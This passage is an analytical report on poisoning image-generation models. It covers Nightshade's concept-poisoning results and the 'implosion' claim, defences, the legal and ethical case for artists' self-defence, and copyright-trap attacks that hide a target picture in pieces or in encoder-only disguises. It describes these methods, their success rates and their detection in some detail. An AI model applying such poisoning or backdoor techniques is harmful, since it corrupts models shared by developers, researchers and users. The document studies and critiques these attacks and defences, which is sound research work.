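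The theorem also doesn't show that a model with high AD implodes, which Ding and colleagues present as a conjecture. They suggest that once AD exceeds what a practical network can learn, the network ends up with a weighted average of the conflicting pictures linked to each word. That average may not correspond to any real picture, in which case the output would be noise. They can't give the AD value at which this happens because it depends on the model.

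The conjecture is plausible, but implosion occurs only if the network responds to conflicting training pairs by drawing something in between. In the toy dataset, half of the "dog" pairs point to a dog and half to a hat. A generator with enough capacity could draw a dog half the time and a hat the other half, and both would be good pictures.

### Tests across models and datasets

In most of their tests, Ding and colleagues updated an existing model on 50,000 image-text pairs from LAION-Aesthetics, with 40 poison samples per concept. They call this a weak attack, and it is weak for any single concept, but poisoning 100, 250 or 500 concepts brings the poison to 8%, 20% or 40% of the data.

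They then had each model generate five images for each of 1,000 common concepts. An image counted as accurate if its CLIP score was above 0.236, which 90% of images from clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 exceed. It counted as usable if it also scored above 6.5 on a model that predicts visual appeal. They avoided FID because other researchers had found it a poor guide to visual quality. The table gives the percentage of usable images.

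| Model and type of poison | 0 concepts | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, dirty-label | 88 | 58 | 42 | 36 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, clean-label | 88 | 66 | 55 | 47 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, dirty-label | 89 | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| SDXL, dirty-label | 88 | 50 | 46 | 38 |
| Trained from scratch, dirty-label | 73 | 52 | 47 | 48 |

(The model trained from scratch learned from 150,000 pairs. The paper gives 40 poison samples per concept here too, but the AD values fit about 120.)

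Poisoning 500 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with dirty-label data also damaged images for words that weren't poisoned. Only 34% of those images were accurate, compared with 37% for poisoned words. When a single concept was poisoned with 1% of the data, accuracy was 12% for that concept and 83% for unpoisoned ones. Poisoning rarer words did about as much damage as poisoning common ones. After 500 nouns ranked around 1,500th to 2,000th in frequency were poisoned, 39% of images of more common, unpoisoned things were usable, compared with 38% when the 500 most common nouns were poisoned.

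Poisoning 500 concepts also disrupted the model's cross-attention maps. The maps for unpoisoned words such as "seashell" and "balloon" turned into scattered noise. For prompts with two objects, such as a dog wearing a hat, the maps for the two words looked much the same, so the model no longer linked each word to its own part of the picture.

Still, the decline is gradual. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a usable picture about one time in three even when 40% of its update was poison. "Implosion" suggests a more sudden and complete failure than these figures show.

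Clean-label poison had to target about two and a half times as many concepts as dirty-label poison to do similar damage. Poisoning 250 concepts with clean labels left 55% of images usable, while poisoning 100 with dirty labels left 58%. Ding and colleagues attribute this to clean-label poison's lower AD, since CLIP still matches a perturbed dog picture to the caption "dog". However, the generator trains on the output of its own image encoder, which the perturbation is designed to change. A simpler explanation is that the perturbation moves a picture's encoding only part of the way to the destination concept.

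The researchers suspect that Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL are damaged more because their image encoders or decoders are overfitted and handle unusual encodings badly. The evidence for this is mixed. SDXL did worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 poisoned concepts but slightly better with 250 and 500. Version 2.1 did far worse throughout, but it has the same encoder as version 1.5 and a different decoder. Many of its images were a single block of colour, which also suggests the decoder is the problem.

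A model trained on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in only ten classes, did not implode. Performance dropped on the poisoned classes, but it did not get steadily worse on the others as the team poisoned more classes. For ImageNet, the team first trained a clean model on the full dataset, then updated it on 5,000 pictures from 100 classes. Mislabelling ten of those classes lowered accuracy on unpoisoned classes only from 74% to 72%. Accuracy fell to 57% with 50 classes mislabelled and to 19% with all 100, when every picture in the update was poisoned.

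These tests support AD only in part. For dirty-label poison, feature AD rose almost linearly with the poison's share of the data, from 0.514 with none to 0.608 at 20% and 0.703 at 40%. Structure AD fell slightly, although it rises in the toy example and the proof. AD also ranks some models wrongly. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 47% usable images after clean-label poisoning, with an AD of 0.465, but 58% after dirty-label poisoning, with a higher AD of 0.470. In practice, AD mostly reflects how many pairs are visibly mismatched.

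### Repairing the model

Ding and colleagues examined three common defences against clean-label poison. With the first, an alignment filter, removing the worst-scoring half of the poison would also discard 21% of the clean pairs, so the poison's share in the 500-concept test would only fall from 40% to about 30%. Another defence drops the samples on which the model makes the largest errors. The team used each sample's contribution to AD as a stand-in for its error and found that clean and poisoned samples overlapped too much for this to work.

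Further training on clean data helped more but didn't restore the model. A Stable Diffusion 1.5 model with 500 poisoned concepts produced accurate images 57% of the time. Training it on another 5,000 clean pairs raised this to 66%, 10,000 to 70% and 30,000 to 73%, compared with 90% for a clean model.

They therefore recommend going back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the poisoned update. They didn't test this, but a copy saved before the update can't contain its poison. The developer loses whatever else the model learned from the update and has to find cleaner data before trying again. A developer who trained from scratch on poisoned data may have no clean copy at all.

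A company that tests a model before release would also notice implosion, because a third or more of the model's pictures would be unusable. The likely result is a wasted training run. Damage to one or two words is easier to overlook, and a developer who finds it late may not know which checkpoint is clean.

### Evidence from outside Chicago

The closest outside test, from four Chinese universities, only partly confirms implosion. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Nightshade as a comparison for their own backdoor attack. Eight simulated attackers poisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, targeting 50 to 500 concepts in total. On LAION prompts without a backdoor trigger, the share of images that matched the prompt, as measured by CLIP, fell from 96% to 81% with 50 concepts and to 57% with 500.

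But FID rose only from 18.7 to 21.6, whereas it roughly tripled in Shan and colleagues' SDXL test. The model seems to have drawn reasonable pictures of the wrong things rather than random noise. Some of the prompts may also have named poisoned concepts, so part of the drop may just be the ordinary effect of poisoning those words. In the same test, Wang and colleagues' own attack planted 500 wrong associations, each active only with its trigger, and 93% of images for ordinary prompts still matched their prompts. A model can evidently learn hundreds of wrong associations and still draw ordinary prompts correctly if the wrong associations don't conflict with the true ones.

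Other outside evidence shows that a large share of bad captions isn't enough to cause implosion. For *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024), Chen, Han and colleagues trained latent diffusion models from scratch on ImageNet and Conceptual Captions 3M after randomly swapping up to 20% of the labels or captions. Swapping up to 7.5% improved the images. Beyond that, quality gradually declined, though on some measures the models still beat those trained on clean data. They report no implosion even at 20%, the same share of poisoned data as when Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts.

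The difference probably comes from how consistent the errors are. With random swaps, about 80% of the pictures for any word are still right, and the wrong ones show many different things, so their effects largely cancel. A poisoner gives each targeted word many pictures of the same wrong thing. Feature AD would be about equally high for both datasets, because it averages the mismatches regardless of whether they agree with one another. The training also differed, since Chen and colleagues trained from scratch while the SDXL test used a finished model and trained it only briefly, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of consistency.

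## The case for poisoning as artists' self-defence

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way for artists to protect their work, although it doesn't stop anyone from copying a picture. They argue that artists can't prevent AI companies from collecting their art and so need a way to make unlicensed collection costly. The team released Nightshade as a free app in January 2024. Ben Zhao, the computer science professor who leads the project, compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so nobody steals it from the office fridge.

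### Opt-outs that nobody can check

Artists who don't want their work used as training data can ask companies not to collect it. Website owners can post a robots.txt file, a text file listing the pages crawlers should not visit. Some companies and art sites also keep opt-out lists. Shan and colleagues point out that compliance with both is voluntary and that outsiders can't verify it. On the Nightshade website, quoted in MediaNama (2024), the team adds that model trainers have ignored opt-out lists and can do so without consequences.

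Opting out can also take a lot of work. In 2023, artists had to submit their pictures to OpenAI one by one, according to Digital Trends' *New 'poisoning' tool spells trouble for AI text-to-image tech*. Fordham IPLJ's *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (2024), a law journal's blog post, notes that OpenAI's form covers only future datasets, so pictures already in a dataset presumably stay there. A robots.txt file applies only to the site that posts it, whereas a perturbation stays with a picture when a fan copies it to another site.

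Companies are less free to ignore opt-outs in the European Union. Its 2019 copyright directive lets them mine published works unless the owner has reserved that right, and for online works the reservation must be machine-readable. Ignoring such a notice can therefore be unlawful. Compliance is still hard to verify because companies disclose little about where their data comes from, as Cooper, Martens and colleagues point out in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (2025).

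Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and early ones often failed. Fordham IPLJ describes the dismissal of cases against OpenAI and Google, but the court in the OpenAI case objected to a rambling complaint and did not decide whether scraping is legal. In *Meet Nightshade*, an interview by Jon Keegan (2023), Shan described a "huge power asymmetry" between individual artists and big companies. Zhao said on a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade was meant to give copyright "a little bit of teeth".

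Artists can also make their work harder to reach. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works* mentions paywalls, login pages and a tool that detects and blocks scrapers, though Zhao says blockers don't always stop large operations. Some artists leave the big platforms, as BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* reported in November 2026. Most of these options shrink an artist's audience. Poison lets artists keep posting in public, which probably explains much of its appeal.

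### Would poison make companies pay?

The Nightshade team says on its website that it wants to make unlicensed data expensive enough that companies would rather pay artists for a licence, and that it doesn't aim to break models.

A simple model shows what this would take. Suppose a company could license the pictures it wants for a price $L$. If it scrapes them instead, it can train on everything and accept a probability $p$ of damage costing $H$. Or it can filter out the poison at a cost $F$, which includes the value of the pictures it throws away. Scraping itself costs little, so licensing is cheaper only if

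$$L < \min(pH,\; F)$$

Poison can therefore never push a company to pay more than the cost of the cheapest way around it.

The cost of filtering depends mostly on the speed of the detector. If a detector needed one second of GPU time per picture, screening the 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic would take about 167,000 GPU-hours. At $4 an hour, the rate implied by Shan and colleagues' estimate for the first Stable Diffusion, that would cost about $670,000, slightly more than the whole training run. A detector that handled 100 pictures a second would reduce the cost to about $6,700, which would give developers little reason to negotiate with artists.

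The company would also lose the pictures it filtered out, but losing any one artist's pictures may matter little to it. WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a press release from August 2026, describes MIT research suggesting that the link between particular training pictures and a model's output disappears as datasets grow. The researchers found that this often holds even for all of an artist's pictures. If so, artists have bargaining power only as a large group.

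The Brown Political Review similarly objects that a lone artist who uses Nightshade won't meaningfully damage a large model and so gains nothing. It says millions of poisoned images are needed, far more than Shan and colleagues' figure of a hundred or so per concept. Even if the lower figure is right, enough of the artist's pictures would have to be scraped and get through the filters.

The app's design may help artists coordinate. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the attack is strongest when all pictures of a concept get the same disguise. The artist only confirms a one-word tag for the main subject. If the app gives everyone who enters "car" the same destination concept, artists who have never met can add to one another's attack.

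Poisoning also has to deter companies that may not know it has harmed them. In principle, a company only has to believe that scraped art is risky, and the publicity around Nightshade could be enough to convince it. Zhao told Document Journal (2023) that companies might slow down, develop countermeasures or restrict what they collect, and that the risk to them is "by design".

But it is hard for developers to keep believing in the risk if they see no damage. If a model draws bad dogs, they may blame poor captions or a training bug. If they never notice a problem, they will probably lower their estimate of $p$. They would notice if the model imploded, but that takes far more poison. Shan told Keegan in 2023 that it was unclear whether companies saw poisoning as a serious concern, which is a separate question from whether there is evidence that it has harmed commercial models.

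Companies also need to be able to avoid the harm by behaving well. A company that obeys every robots.txt file can still collect poisoned images that other people have reposted, so poisoning gives it little incentive to respect opt-outs. The incentive to license images is stronger, provided the artist then supplies clean files.

### What happens if companies filter the poison out

Shan and colleagues argue that artists benefit even when a company detects the poison, because a company that filters out poisoned pictures is in effect honouring a do-not-train request. "In some sense, we also win in those cases," Shan told Keegan.

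This benefits artists who mainly want to be left out, but it falls short of the larger goal. Artists receive no payment when their pictures are filtered out, and their older, unpoisoned pictures stay in the dataset. Filtering also keeps poisoned pictures out of training only if the company discards the ones it finds. A company might instead try to remove the perturbation and train on the cleaned picture. The University of Cambridge reported in June 2025 that researchers had found serious weaknesses in both Glaze and Nightshade.

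The team's own advice also conflicts with this argument. The user guide recommends that artists not label their pictures as "Nightshaded", because trainers would then filter them out, which would defeat the poison's purpose. An artist who only wanted to be excluded should label every picture, even those they never poisoned. Hiding the poison makes sense if the aim is to damage models that train on it, or at least to make that threat believable.

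### How Glaze differs from Nightshade

Nightshade's predecessor, Glaze, deals with the narrower problem of imitation by someone who fine-tunes a model on one artist's work. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes "style cloaks" that disrupt this imitation. The University of Chicago's Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model treats as a modern abstract in the manner of Jackson Pollock, so an imitator who trains a model on such pictures gets the wrong style.

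| | Glaze | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| What it disguises | The artist's style | The picture's main subject |
| Which model it is meant to affect | A copy fine-tuned on one artist's pictures | A base model that all users share |
| Who has to use it | The artist | Enough artists to corrupt a concept |
| Who benefits | The artist | Artists in general, if companies start to license |

Glaze can help an artist even if nobody else uses it, but it is less effective for styles that base models have already learned well, such as impressionism or the look of the game Genshin Impact. Nightshade does little to protect the artist's own style. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page therefore advises artists whose style others might imitate to run Nightshade first and then Glaze, rather than post pictures with Nightshade alone.

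According to the guide, Glaze and Nightshade "step on each other's toes a bit", and using both may increase visible artefacts, according to the download page. When the app was released, the team was still testing how the tools interact and working on a combined version. Glaze changes pixels that Nightshade has already adjusted, so it could weaken the poison, but neither page gives an estimate of how much.

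The process is also slow on an ordinary computer. According to the guide, a picture that takes 20 minutes without a GPU can take five hours if other programs use up the memory. A portfolio of 100 pictures would therefore take between 33 and 500 hours for Nightshade alone. The team offers a free, invitation-only web version of Glaze because many artists work on phones and tablets.

Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who tested both tools before their release, told Scientific American that processing one picture can take hours. She can sometimes see the changes, which she called a "necessary sacrifice". Both tools leave clearer marks on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so they probably spoil a cartoonist's work more than that of someone who paints in heavy oils. Artists can lower Nightshade's intensity to make the marks fainter, but this also weakens the poison.

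The Brown Political Review warns that the tools could also give artists a false sense of security, leading them to upload work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze website says the tool isn't a permanent solution, since a future algorithm could expose pictures that are protected today. Artists can't add better protection to copies that scrapers already have.

### Who bears the damage

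The hot sauce comparison is partly misleading because only the thief eats the stolen lunch, whereas a poisoned base model gives bad pictures to everyone who uses it. Shan accepted in the Keegan interview that there might be collateral damage but said it was worth it to give artists a way to fight back.

That trade is defensible for image generators, because the usual harm to a user is a wrong picture, and a company that notices the problem can often go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (Schoettner, 2026), a set of university slides, includes the related argument that people who poison data to protect their privacy are often responding to earlier misuse. But the slides also list manipulated organ transplant lists among the risks of poisoning, and a wronged person would need a far better justification to interfere with such a system.

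The objection that the damage may fall on the wrong developers is harder to answer. Poison works best against a model whose image encoder the attacker can use, which usually means an open model. Academic groups and small developers also tend to rely on public lists of image links, while a large company can buy stock photographs and build its own filters. The Nightshade team distinguishes research from commercial use, but a poisoned picture affects both in the same way. Researchers can now avoid most artists' poison by using openly licensed collections such as GPIC and Public Domain 12M, though these hold far fewer pictures than LAION.

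Vandals and businesses can use the method too. Keegan asked Shan about two possibilities raised in the Nightshade paper. A carmaker could make prompts for "luxury cars" produce its own model, and a company such as Disney could replace its characters with generic ones. Zhao has acknowledged the risk of malicious use, but he says in AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, a copy of an *MIT Technology Review* article, that attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to the largest models.

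That reply also weakens the case for self-defence, because artists need as many poisoned samples as vandals do, whether that is a hundred or thousands. The team can more reasonably say that it gave AI companies advance notice and that the weakness existed before anyone published it. Anyone could already have posted cats captioned as dogs, although Nightshade made the poison much harder to see.

### Is it abuse, or a crime?

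OpenAI's best-known comment on the tools came from a spokesperson answering questions from *MIT Technology Review*. As 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* reports, the spokesperson wouldn't discuss data poisoning directly but said the company was always working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". The remark doesn't support 80 Level's inference that the tools work, since companies also guard against attacks that have never succeeded.

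MediaNama mentions web users who called Nightshade "tantamount to a cyberattack". *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes the practice as sabotage and a form of protest. The monitor carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent official OECD views. Artists can answer that they only post pictures on their own pages, and that AI companies choose to download them.

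That answer has some legal force in the United States, where the main anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Legal scholars began examining how the Act applies to machine learning well before Nightshade. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking* (2018), by specialists in law, computer security and machine learning, used the Act to study how attacks on learning systems change the nature of hacking. A later paper, whose abstract Schneier (2020) reproduced in *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA*, found that courts disagreed about how to interpret the Act and that this disagreement affected poisoning attacks.

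The Supreme Court has since narrowed one part of that dispute in *Van Buren v. United States*, by asking whether a technical barrier kept the person out of the part of the computer they reached. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions bypass such a barrier and so count as unauthorised access. His argument doesn't easily apply to artists, because the company's crawler collects their images, and they don't bypass a barrier or take information from the company.

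Another part of the Act may be a greater risk, because it covers anyone who knowingly transmits information and by doing so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. A court would have to decide whether posting a picture for a crawler to find counts as transmission, and whether a false link between "dog" and cats counts as damage. Intent would matter too. The team's statement that it doesn't want to break models would help an artist, while Zhao's remark that the risk is "by design" might not.

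Lawyers' comments don't settle whether poisoning is legal. Bick (2024), writing for practitioners, calls it a "legal self-help technique", but he describes it as modifying the AI algorithm, which artists who post pictures don't do. Schoettner found little information on the question and pointed to Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to give certain AI systems suitable protection against poisoning but doesn't forbid anyone from posting altered pictures.

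Copyright law is also unsettled. In the United States, the main dispute is whether training without permission is fair use, an exception that allows some unlicensed copying. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) still listed this question among the key concerns in a background paper for a December 2025 hearing. The artists' claim to be defending their rights would be stronger if courts ruled that such training infringes copyright, and weaker if they ruled for the companies. But even if companies may copy a picture, its creator isn't obviously obliged to publish one that is good for training.

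Companies might also complain that poison distorts their product and harms their reputation. *Protective Poison*, a blog post from Canada's Allard School of Law, considers this complaint under copyright law and argues that AI models lack the skill and judgement that copyright protection requires.

### The wider movement to poison AI

By 2026, people with very different aims were using or promoting data poisoning. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group created in January had 46,000 followers by August, and that coordinated groups once got a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Foley's *This free font "poisons" AI* (2026) reports that designers released ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to pollute unauthorised training data, in July. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt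 ChatGPT and Gemini* described poisoning as both a protest and a security concern, with a large risk of collateral damage.

The Poison Fountain project, launched in January 2026, has a more hostile aim than Nightshade. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to faulty code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project, on its website, calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it wants to damage such systems. A company can't avoid being a target by paying for its data. The Nightshade team gives companies that option, so its argument for deterrence doesn't justify campaigns that offer no such option.

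Some critics of AI companies doubt that poisoning is useful as protest. In *AI poisoning*, a Polish blog post from October, Wilkowski (2026) discusses a debate over whether it is a new form of civil disobedience. He accepts that people can often manipulate models by poisoning them, but finds it hard to see poisoning as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

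## Poison that makes a model reproduce a copyrighted picture

Nightshade stops a model from drawing what the user asked for. Poison can also make a model draw a particular copyrighted picture that its developer never used. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, describe a copyright owner who plants poison in the training data, waits for the company to release its model, and tries prompts until the picture comes out. The owner then sues, using the output as proof of copying.

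A court might well find this convincing. According to *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025), claimants typically prove this kind of infringement by showing that a model's outputs reproduce their works or closely resemble them. If the company had actually used the picture, its owner could point to it in the training data, so the attack mainly threatens careful developers, who remove copyrighted works and expect this to protect them. The attack may not have happened yet. *CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on defending against it, describes such attacks as still in the research phase.

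### Two conditions and a similarity score

The attack, called SilentBadDiffusion, has to meet two conditions. The poisoned model's output must closely resemble the target picture, and no poison picture may do so:

$$F\big(\tilde{M}(y^t),\, x^t\big) > \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x \in D^*} F(x, x^t) < \tau$$

Here $x^t$ is the target picture, $y^t$ is the prompt that triggers the copy, $\tilde{M}$ is the model trained on the poisoned data, and $D^*$ is the set of poison pictures. $F$ scores how alike two pictures are. The researchers set $\delta$ to 0.5 and $\tau$ slightly below the score of the clean picture most like the target. Someone who searches the data for near-copies will therefore find at least one clean picture before any of the poison. In a check on 400 pictures of Pokemon characters, the poison picture most like the target ranked about 18th on average.

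For $F$, they use Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD), a network that turns each picture into a vector, and score two pictures by the cosine similarity of their vectors. *CopyJudge* (2025) explains that SSCD learns to ignore image transformations, so a cropped or recoloured copy should still score high. The 0.5 threshold comes from earlier studies of copying by diffusion models.

That threshold is a rough guide at best. Wang, Shen and colleagues scored a pair of images from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and got 0.47. They take this as support for a threshold of 0.5, but the score is below that threshold, so the generated image wouldn't count as a copy. Pokemon pictures scored 0.49 on average against their closest match among the clean pictures. Different characters in the same drawing style can therefore come very close to the threshold,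 and some of the outputs counted as copies may just be similar-looking creatures. The researchers acknowledge that SSCD and human judges can disagree, but say that nobody could compare so many pictures by hand.

### Hiding a picture in pieces

SilentBadDiffusion splits the target into recognisable parts and gives each part a short descriptive phrase. For a Pokemon character, the phrases might be "blue body", "smooth tail" and "finned ears". The attacker then creates new pictures that each contain one of the parts. One might show the finned ears on a different creature, with a caption that includes "finned ears". The attacker relies mostly on existing AI tools to name the parts, cut them out and paint new scenes around them. The targets had just under five parts on average, and each part appeared in many different pictures.

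During training, the model learns to connect each phrase with its part. The attacker then writes a prompt that lists all the phrases, and the model draws all the parts in one picture. None of the poison pictures looks much like the target, and the captions are accurate, so there is no obvious reason for an alignment filter to reject them. The attacker doesn't need to know which image encoder the victim uses, because the poison contains no hidden perturbation.

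Guo and colleagues found that the model also memorises the position of each part, which a list of parts doesn't include. When training pictures repeatedly showed a feature in the same position with the same prompt, the model reproduced it there. When they kept the prompt but changed the feature's direction from picture to picture, the model no longer memorised it.

The model must also be able to combine parts it has never seen together. To improve this ability, Wang, Shen and colleagues split up a few other, unprotected pictures in the same way and added the pieces to the training data. With four such pictures, the share of outputs that copied the target rose from 33% to 64% for Pokemon characters and from 48% to 70% for targets made with Midjourney. The increase supports their explanation, but this method requires the attacker to plant more doctored pictures.

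Buying expired domains, as the researchers suggest, is of limited use because the attack depends on the captions, which they acknowledge are harder to change than images. The copyright owner would probably have to post the poison on a new website and hope that a crawler collects it.

### How often it works

In the main tests, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a mix of clean and poisoned data. The clean data was the other 842 pictures in the same collection for Pokemon targets, and 3,000 pictures from LAION for Midjourney targets. At 10% poison, the mix includes about 94 poison pictures with the Pokemon data and 333 with the LAION data. The team attacked 20 targets in each setting and generated 100 images per target. The reproduction rate is the share of those images with an SSCD score above 0.5.

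Guo and colleagues later repeated the attack in their study of defences, and Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) did so in *ME* while trying to strengthen it. The table compares the reproduction rates in the original paper and these two.

| Targets | Poison share | Wang, Shen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokemon | 5% | 9% | 7% | 59% |
| Pokemon | 10% | 33% | 15% | 65% |
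| Pokemon | 15% | 37% | 16% | 68% |
| Midjourney | 5% | 17% | 21% | 47% |
| Midjourney | 10% | 48% | 30% | 52% |
| Midjourney | 15% | 55% | 36% | 54% |

All three teams got the attack to work, but their rates for Pokemon targets at 10% poison differ by a factor of more than four. They used different clean data for the Midjourney targets, and each averaged over only 10 or 20 targets. The choice of target probably matters a lot. Yang and colleagues also tried emojis, characters from the Naruto series and photographs of birds, and found most of those pictures unsuitable because some parts were too large to hide and others too small for the model to learn. An owner with a large portfolio could pick a suitable picture, but an owner with only one valuable picture might not be able to use the attack.

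Even the lower rates could be enough for a lawsuit, since the owner can keep generating images and needs only one good copy. A greater limitation is that the model trained on the same data 100 times. At 10% poison, the first copy appeared after an average of 51 passes through the data for Pokemon targets and 36 for Midjourney targets. That much repetition is plausible when fine-tuning a model on a small collection, but much less so when training a base model on hundreds of millions of pictures. The rate also falls as the amount of clean data grows.

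The attacker may also get only some of the poison into the data. Yang and colleagues tested this with Midjourney targets and 500 clean pictures. With all 118 poison pictures, the original attack reproduced the target 38% of the time, but with six it never succeeded. Putting two parts in each picture raised the rate to 68% with all 118 but only 0.2% with six. Another version put in three parts and kept only their fine detail, so that the poison would look less like the target. With six pictures, it succeeded 13% of the time. These averages seem noisy, since the two-part version did better with 59 poison pictures (84%) than with 118.

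### A defence that begins with the copy

Guo and colleagues' defence takes an image in which the model has copied the target and estimates how much each training picture contributed to it, considering only the parts of the picture named in the prompt. With 10% poison, 77% of the pictures it flagged in the Pokemon data were poison, and it found 60% of all the poison. For the Midjourney targets, the figures were 88% and 57%. The team then retrained the model with a penalty for learning the flagged pictures. Across all their tests, this reduced the reproduction rate by an average of 57%.

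This method wouldn't stop a lawsuit, because the model still copied the Pokemon targets about 31% of the time and the Midjourney targets 22% of the time. It also needs a copy to start from, so a company can't easily use it to screen a whole dataset before training. It might be more useful after a claim, when the owner has to produce the copy. The company could then look for the training pictures that caused the copying. If the company had collected those pictures from a list of links, their web addresses might lead back to the owner.

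### Are stronger models easier to attack?

The paper's title states that stronger diffusion models are easier to attack. The proposed reason is that a better model follows long prompts more closely and combines more parts correctly. The evidence is a set of tests on five versions of Stable Diffusion, each with 10% poison.

| Stable Diffusion version | Pokemon targets | Midjourney targets |
|---|---|---|
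| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 13% | 33% |
| 1.3 | 31% | 45% |
| 1.4 | 33% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 45% |

The rise from version 1.1 to 1.4 is large and appears for both kinds of target. But these versions of one model differ mainly in how much further training they had on LAION, so the results don't show what happens with a larger model or a different design. Most of the increase came by version 1.3, and the later differences of two or three points could easily be chance. Version 1.5 had more training than 1.3 but did about as well. Wang, Shen and colleagues point to an outside evaluation that rated 1.5 slightly below 1.4, which fits their explanation.

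The extra training may also have helped by making the later versions, which were trained on more web pictures, more familiar with Pokemon characters or Midjourney's usual style. The team checked that the unpoisoned version 1.4 couldn't reproduce the example targets, even with prompts optimised for the purpose, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. But a picture in a familiar style could still be easier for a model to learn.

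The two follow-up papers don't settle the question, because their attacks targeted only the same five versions. The title's claim is therefore plausible when one early model is trained further, but it is untested on the much more capable generators that companies use now.

### A picture that only the encoder recognises

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, hide the whole protected work in a single picture. Their method resembles the one Nightshade uses to disguise a cat as a dog, except that the picture's encoded form has to match one specific work and not just a typical example of a concept. They begin with an innocent base picture $x_b$ and search for a disguise $x_d$ that looks like it but has nearly the same encoding as the protected picture $x_c$:

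$$\min_{x_d}\; \alpha\, D_1(x_b, x_d) + D_2\big(\mathcal{E}(x_c), \mathcal{E}(x_d)\big)$$

$D_1$ measures the visible difference between the base picture and the disguise, and $D_2$ measures the distance between the two encodings. If the weight $\alpha$ is too small, the protected work is visible in the disguise, and if it is too large, the disguise hides the work but the model learns nothing about it. The method requires the victim's encoder but not a false caption.

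The main tests used textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning in which a program learns the meaning of one new word from three to five pictures and leaves the model itself unchanged. After training on photographs of a water bottle with a hidden letter "A", the model drew the letter. It produced sunflowers like Van Gogh's after training on disguises that looked like sketches of houses, and it painted in the style of *The Starry Night* after training on what looked like watercolours. (These works stood in for copyrighted ones.)

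Hiding a detailed picture was much harder than hiding a letter. The sunflower disguises worked only when the sketch had a blurred copy of the painting as its background, so they kept the original's colours. Those with a white background failed. Mirroring the disguises, which many training programs do at random, also made it hard for the model to learn the sunflowers. Computing disguises for both orientations partly fixed this.

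In all but one of these tests, the model learned only from disguises, including when the researchers fine-tuned models with DreamBooth, which changes the drawing network. In the exception, they trained a face generator on 1,000 clean portraits and 100 disguised ones, and three of the 20 images it generated showed the hidden letter. But the 100 disguises were five pictures repeated 20 times each, and a pipeline that removes duplicates would have kept just five. The generator also had no text prompts. The result is very weak evidence about training a large text-to-image model.

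The disguise is also easy to expose, because running it through the encoder and then the decoder reveals the protected work. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a two-step check. An investigator first looks for training pictures whose encodings are close to that of the protected work, then decodes those encodings. In their small tests, the first step alone found every disguise and raised no false alarms.

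If the investigator doesn't know which work to look for, they can flag any picture that changes a lot when encoded and decoded. At thresholds low enough to catch every disguise, this wrongly flagged two of 100 ordinary photographs in the sunflower test, none in the style test and 42 in the letter test. The researchers also tried to make disguises that would look unchanged after decoding, but these no longer taught the model the letter.

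Such a check probably wouldn't catch SilentBadDiffusion, because each of its pictures contains only part of the target and decodes normally. Lu and colleagues mention splitting a work and hiding the pieces in several pictures as a question for future research. SilentBadDiffusion, presented at the same 2024 conference, does essentially that, but its pieces are visible.

### What counts as access to a work

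*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) explains that in the United States, someone who claims that a work was copied has to prove that the new work is substantially similar to the original and that its maker had access to the original, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it. The law allows two people to create similar works independently, so a developer could defend itself by showing that the original was never in its training data.

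Claimants have used the same kind of evidence. Lu and colleagues say that a court let artists proceed with *Andersen v. Stability AI* after a search tool found their pictures in LAION-5B. A search for visible copies would miss both kinds of poison, so a company could wrongly conclude that its data was clean. A company that wanted to use a protected work could also disguise it and point to an apparently clean dataset.

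Something similar happens with text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) took passages that a language model could complete word for word, removed exact copies of them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages, often because near-duplicates remained or because the passage was easy to predict. They also made a model complete a chosen text by training it on data that contained no long run of words from that text. A matching output is therefore weaker evidence of direct copying than it seems.

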